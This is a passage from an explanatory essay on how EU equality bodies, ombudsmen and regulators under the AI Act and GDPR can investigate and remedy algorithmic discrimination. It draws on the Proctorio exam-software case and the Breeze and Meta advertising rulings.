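
In its final ruling, on 17 October 2023, the Institute decided against her on the main point. The university, VU Amsterdam, had argued that students in general had problems with the program, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). The university's statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), reported that the Institute had found no discrimination "in this individual case".

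Those last few words limit what the ruling can show about Proctorio. If the program failed to find 4% of lighter-skinned faces and 12% of darker ones, that would be serious bias, but about one in three of the darker-skinned students with a problem would have had it even without the bias. A single student's experience could therefore neither prove the bias nor rule it out, and proof of the bias would not establish that it had caused her trouble.

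Researchers could measure the difference by asking volunteers with different skin tones to use the program with the same webcam and lighting. With error rates of 4% and 12%, they would need about 180 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A regulator could afford this test, but a student probably couldn't.

The Institute did rule for Pocornie on another point, finding that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint, according to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. An oversight body can use letters and interviews to judge how an organization handled a complaint, regardless of who wrote the software.

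The interim ruling may also have been useful in itself. The Institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, hoped it would encourage anyone who suspected algorithmic discrimination to come forward, whatever the final result.

### Whether persuasion works on a company

If an agency ignores an ombudsman, the ombudsman can usually report to parliament, where members can question the minister in charge. A private company has no minister to question. Bad publicity, lawsuits and the prospect of stricter laws may still put pressure on it, but how much depends heavily on what it sells and to whom. For example, a customer can leave a dating app much more easily than a job applicant can avoid the software that employers use.

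The Dutch Institute's overall record is encouraging. An evaluation summarised in a government letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) found that the Institute's rulings of discrimination lead to measures in more than three-quarters of cases. This rate is high for a body that cannot enforce its rulings, and many of the rulings concern private parties. But it covers every kind of dispute, and most measures are probably much simpler than rebuilding a global advertising system, so it may be a poor guide to how a large technology company would respond.

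Companies sometimes want the advice. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected that its matching algorithm was discriminating against dark-skinned users. In 2023 the Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*). A company is easy to persuade when it already wants to fix the fault and mainly needs to know what the law allows or requires.

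Facebook's job adverts were a harder test. In the campaigners' experiments, for example, women made up 79% of the audience for an advert for pre-school jobs (HRD, *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*). The Institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, 2025). It also told Meta to revise the algorithm, KVIA reported.

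The Institute specified a result and left the method to Meta. This suits an overseer that has never seen the code, because the overseer doesn't have to guess which part of the algorithm is at fault. Compliance is also unusually easy to check without relying on Meta's account, since anyone can buy the same adverts again and see who they reach. If an advert for a mechanic's job still reaches mostly men, Meta has not fixed the problem.

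In the United States, Meta had already agreed to a settlement with the Department of Justice that required it to develop a new system to address discrimination in how it delivered housing adverts, so it could hardly claim that changing the system was impossible. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* contrasts the settlement with Meta's later decision to end its internal diversity programme and loosen its rules on discriminatory content, which could make the Dutch findings harder to act on.

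Housing adverts in America and job adverts in the Netherlands raise much the same technical problem, so the two outcomes are worth comparing. The American government sued Meta and got a new system, while the Dutch Institute could only tell Meta that it ought to build one. The comparison is imperfect because the United States is a bigger market for Meta and housing adverts may earn it less money than job adverts. But it fits the sceptics' view that a large organisation resists expensive changes until somebody can compel it to make them.

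### The right to complain under the EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, strengthens complaints of this kind. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones. Annex III of the Act lists many of the high-risk uses, including some in employment, education and access to essential services. Among them are software that monitors students during exams and software that targets job adverts.

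National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act. They can examine a company's documentation, data sets and source code, require the company to correct faults, and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. This gives them most of the access an ombudsman would want.

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to one of these authorities, even if they are not a victim. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that companies can complain as well as individuals, and so can campaign groups, which is useful when victims cannot see the harm.

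But the authority owes the complainant very little. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, authorities must take complaints "into account" in their work and handle them under their own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and does not guarantee an investigation.

EU data protection law is much stronger on this point. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority must investigate a complaint as far as is appropriate and tell the complainant the outcome. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court. However, the complaint must concern the complainant's own data. An organisation can usually complain only on behalf of someone who has asked it to, although some countries let organisations complain without being asked.

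| | Data protection law | Article 85 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The person whose data is involved, or an organisation acting for them | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach |
| What the complaint must allege | Unlawful use of that person's data | A breach of the AI Act |
| What the authority must do | Investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome | Take the complaint into account |
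| If the authority does not respond | The complainant can sue after three months | The AI Act provides no specific remedy |

A complaint under either law has to allege a breach. Unlike an ombudsman, a regulator enforcing the AI Act can't criticise conduct that was lawful but unfair. Someone worried that a chatbot flatters vulnerable people, for example, would have to identify a rule in the Act that the flattery breaks.

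Complaints about some of the largest companies go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It has sole responsibility for AI built into very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, for products whose maker also developed the general-purpose model they use. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among the platforms. An employer that only advertises on Facebook remains under its national authority.

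The AI Office now has an online complaint form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the suspected breach in detail. If a complaint falls outside the Office's remit, the Office tells the complainant and may, with their consent, pass it to a national regulator or a body that protects fundamental rights. People with a professional connection to an AI company can use a separate channel to report anonymously.

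National complaint routes are less complete. Governments were supposed to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of contact points a year later, three of them provisionally. The Netherlands, where people had already complained about exam software and job adverts, was not on the list. Some of the missing countries may have chosen a regulator without completing the paperwork, but people there would still have trouble finding out whom to contact.

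### What equality bodies can demand

Under Article 77, bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, get access. Each government lists which of its public bodies qualify, and an ombudsman who deals only with maladministration might not be included.

The article originally let these bodies request any documentation that the Act required for the high-risk uses in Annex III, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, changed this procedure. A body must now send its request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the company without undue delay if necessary.

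The change has some advantages. The new wording covers "information" as well as documentation, and it may reach more systems because it no longer mentions Annex III. It also requires a machine-readable format, which matters a lot for analysing 50,000 decisions. A company may find it harder to refuse a market surveillance authority than a small equality body, because the authority can fine it.

The disadvantage is that an equality body now depends on another organisation's speed and judgment. If a government has not appointed an authority, the body has nobody to ask. The amendments partly address this by preserving any power a body already has under other laws to demand information directly. An ombudsman who can require documents from a government agency can therefore still do so, but an equality body that relied on Article 77 to get information from private companies loses that direct access.

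If the documents are not enough to establish whether a high-risk system has breached fundamental rights, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of it. The authority must do this within a reasonable time and involve the body closely, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*. This is the most useful part of Article 77 for an office without engineers. In a case like Pocornie's, the Institute could ask for the controlled experiment with 360 volunteers instead of relying on general research and the university's account.

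The body must keep what it receives confidential. It can still use the material to reach a finding, but may have to leave out the evidence that would convince the public or help another victim.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, so a rejected job applicant would ask the employer, not the software company. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text, which the 2026 amendments did not change.

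The GDPR already provides a right to an explanation, which is why the woman in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could get one. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and only where no other EU law provides the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that these two restrictions may limit its practical effect.

This may be too pessimistic. The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that people base on a computer's output. Many of the most worrying systems are used to inform human decisions. If a computer ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top ten, the recruiter has made the decision, but the other 190 may have been rejected because of the ranking.

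*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, which is the right test. "Our system considered your experience and qualifications" describes the main elements of a decision, in a sense, but gives an applicant nothing to dispute. If she is told "The system recorded two years' experience, and successful applicants had at least four", and she has six years' experience, she can point out the error.

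A complainant must also know that AI was involved before she can ask about it. Experience with New York City's hiring law shows that few complaints arrive when applicants don't know AI was used.

### Rights that have started before the rules they depend on

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Those duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

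| Provision | Applies from | What it lacks until December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85, complaints | 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems that a company could breach |
| Article 77, access for fundamental rights bodies | 2 August 2026 | Most of the documentation that makers of high-risk systems must produce |
| Article 86, explanations | 2 August 2026 | The rules that decide which systems are high-risk |

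Article 86 applies from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until 16 months later. A company that received a request in December 2026 could argue that it had no high-risk system yet. A court might disagree, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit to settle the question.

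People can already complain about other breaches. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies must also disclose some uses of AI.

Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. If a company has sold one copy of a hiring tool by then, it can keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the new requirements. Companies routinely retrain models on fresh data, so it will matter a great deal whether that counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must instead comply by 2 August 2030.

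Even then, the logs may be gone before an overseer asks for them. In Europe, companies and agencies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman generally gives people a year to complain. A European overseer with the same time limit could easily open a case after the company or agency had lawfully deleted the log.

### What binding power adds

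The AI Office handles complaints and has powers that no ombudsman in this area has, which cover all four of an investigator's needs. It can respond to a complaint by ordering a company to provide access to its AI system and explain the system. It can also inspect the company's offices, appoint outside experts and order the company to preserve data, which would solve the problem of the missing logs.

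The penalties are large enough to matter to the biggest companies. For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate or carry out a decision. A company with an annual turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion and daily payments of up to about €14 million.

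Persuasion still plays a part under this system. The Office must show a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it, much as an ombudsman sends out a draft report. It may also hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments to put matters right. If the Office accepts the commitments, it can make them binding, and can reopen the case and fine the company if it breaks them. By contrast, an agency that accepts an ombudsman's recommendation and then does nothing faces, at worst, another critical report.

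These powers are largely untested because the Office has had them only since 27 July 2026 and most of the duties it will enforce are not yet in effect. A Dutch court case gives a better idea of how an order can affect a platform.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must let people choose a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed but switched back to the personalised one whenever a user reopened the app or moved to another section. The digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and on 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered the company to remember each user's choice (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). The court gave Meta two weeks to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. A later document on the Dutch government's publications site,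 Officiële bekendmakingen, gives the deadline as 31 December 2025.

The €5 million alone can't have worried Meta much, since a company with a turnover of €100 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. But the order set out exactly what Meta had to do and by when, and the company could not respond simply by stating that it disagreed, as it could after the Institute's ruling on job adverts.

The court also had an easier task than the Institute. Anyone can check whether an app remembers a setting, and the law required that users have the choice they were losing. Making an advertising algorithm treat men and women fairly is a harder engineering problem, and people disagree about what fair treatment would be. It could mean showing an advert for mechanics to equal numbers of men and women, or to equal shares of the men and women who want such a job. An order that doesn't specify which is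 meant risks a second dispute about compliance, but a judge or regulator must understand the system well to make that choice. Technical expertise can therefore matter more when a body has binding power, because a mistaken order does more damage than a mistaken recommendation.

Enforcement of the AI Act may be weakest against the organisations that ombudsmen usually investigate. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies for breaking the Act. In some countries, a regulator may be able to fine the company that supplied a faulty benefits model but not the agency that used it to stop people's payments. Those people would still depend on the agency being willing to accept an ombudsman's recommendation.
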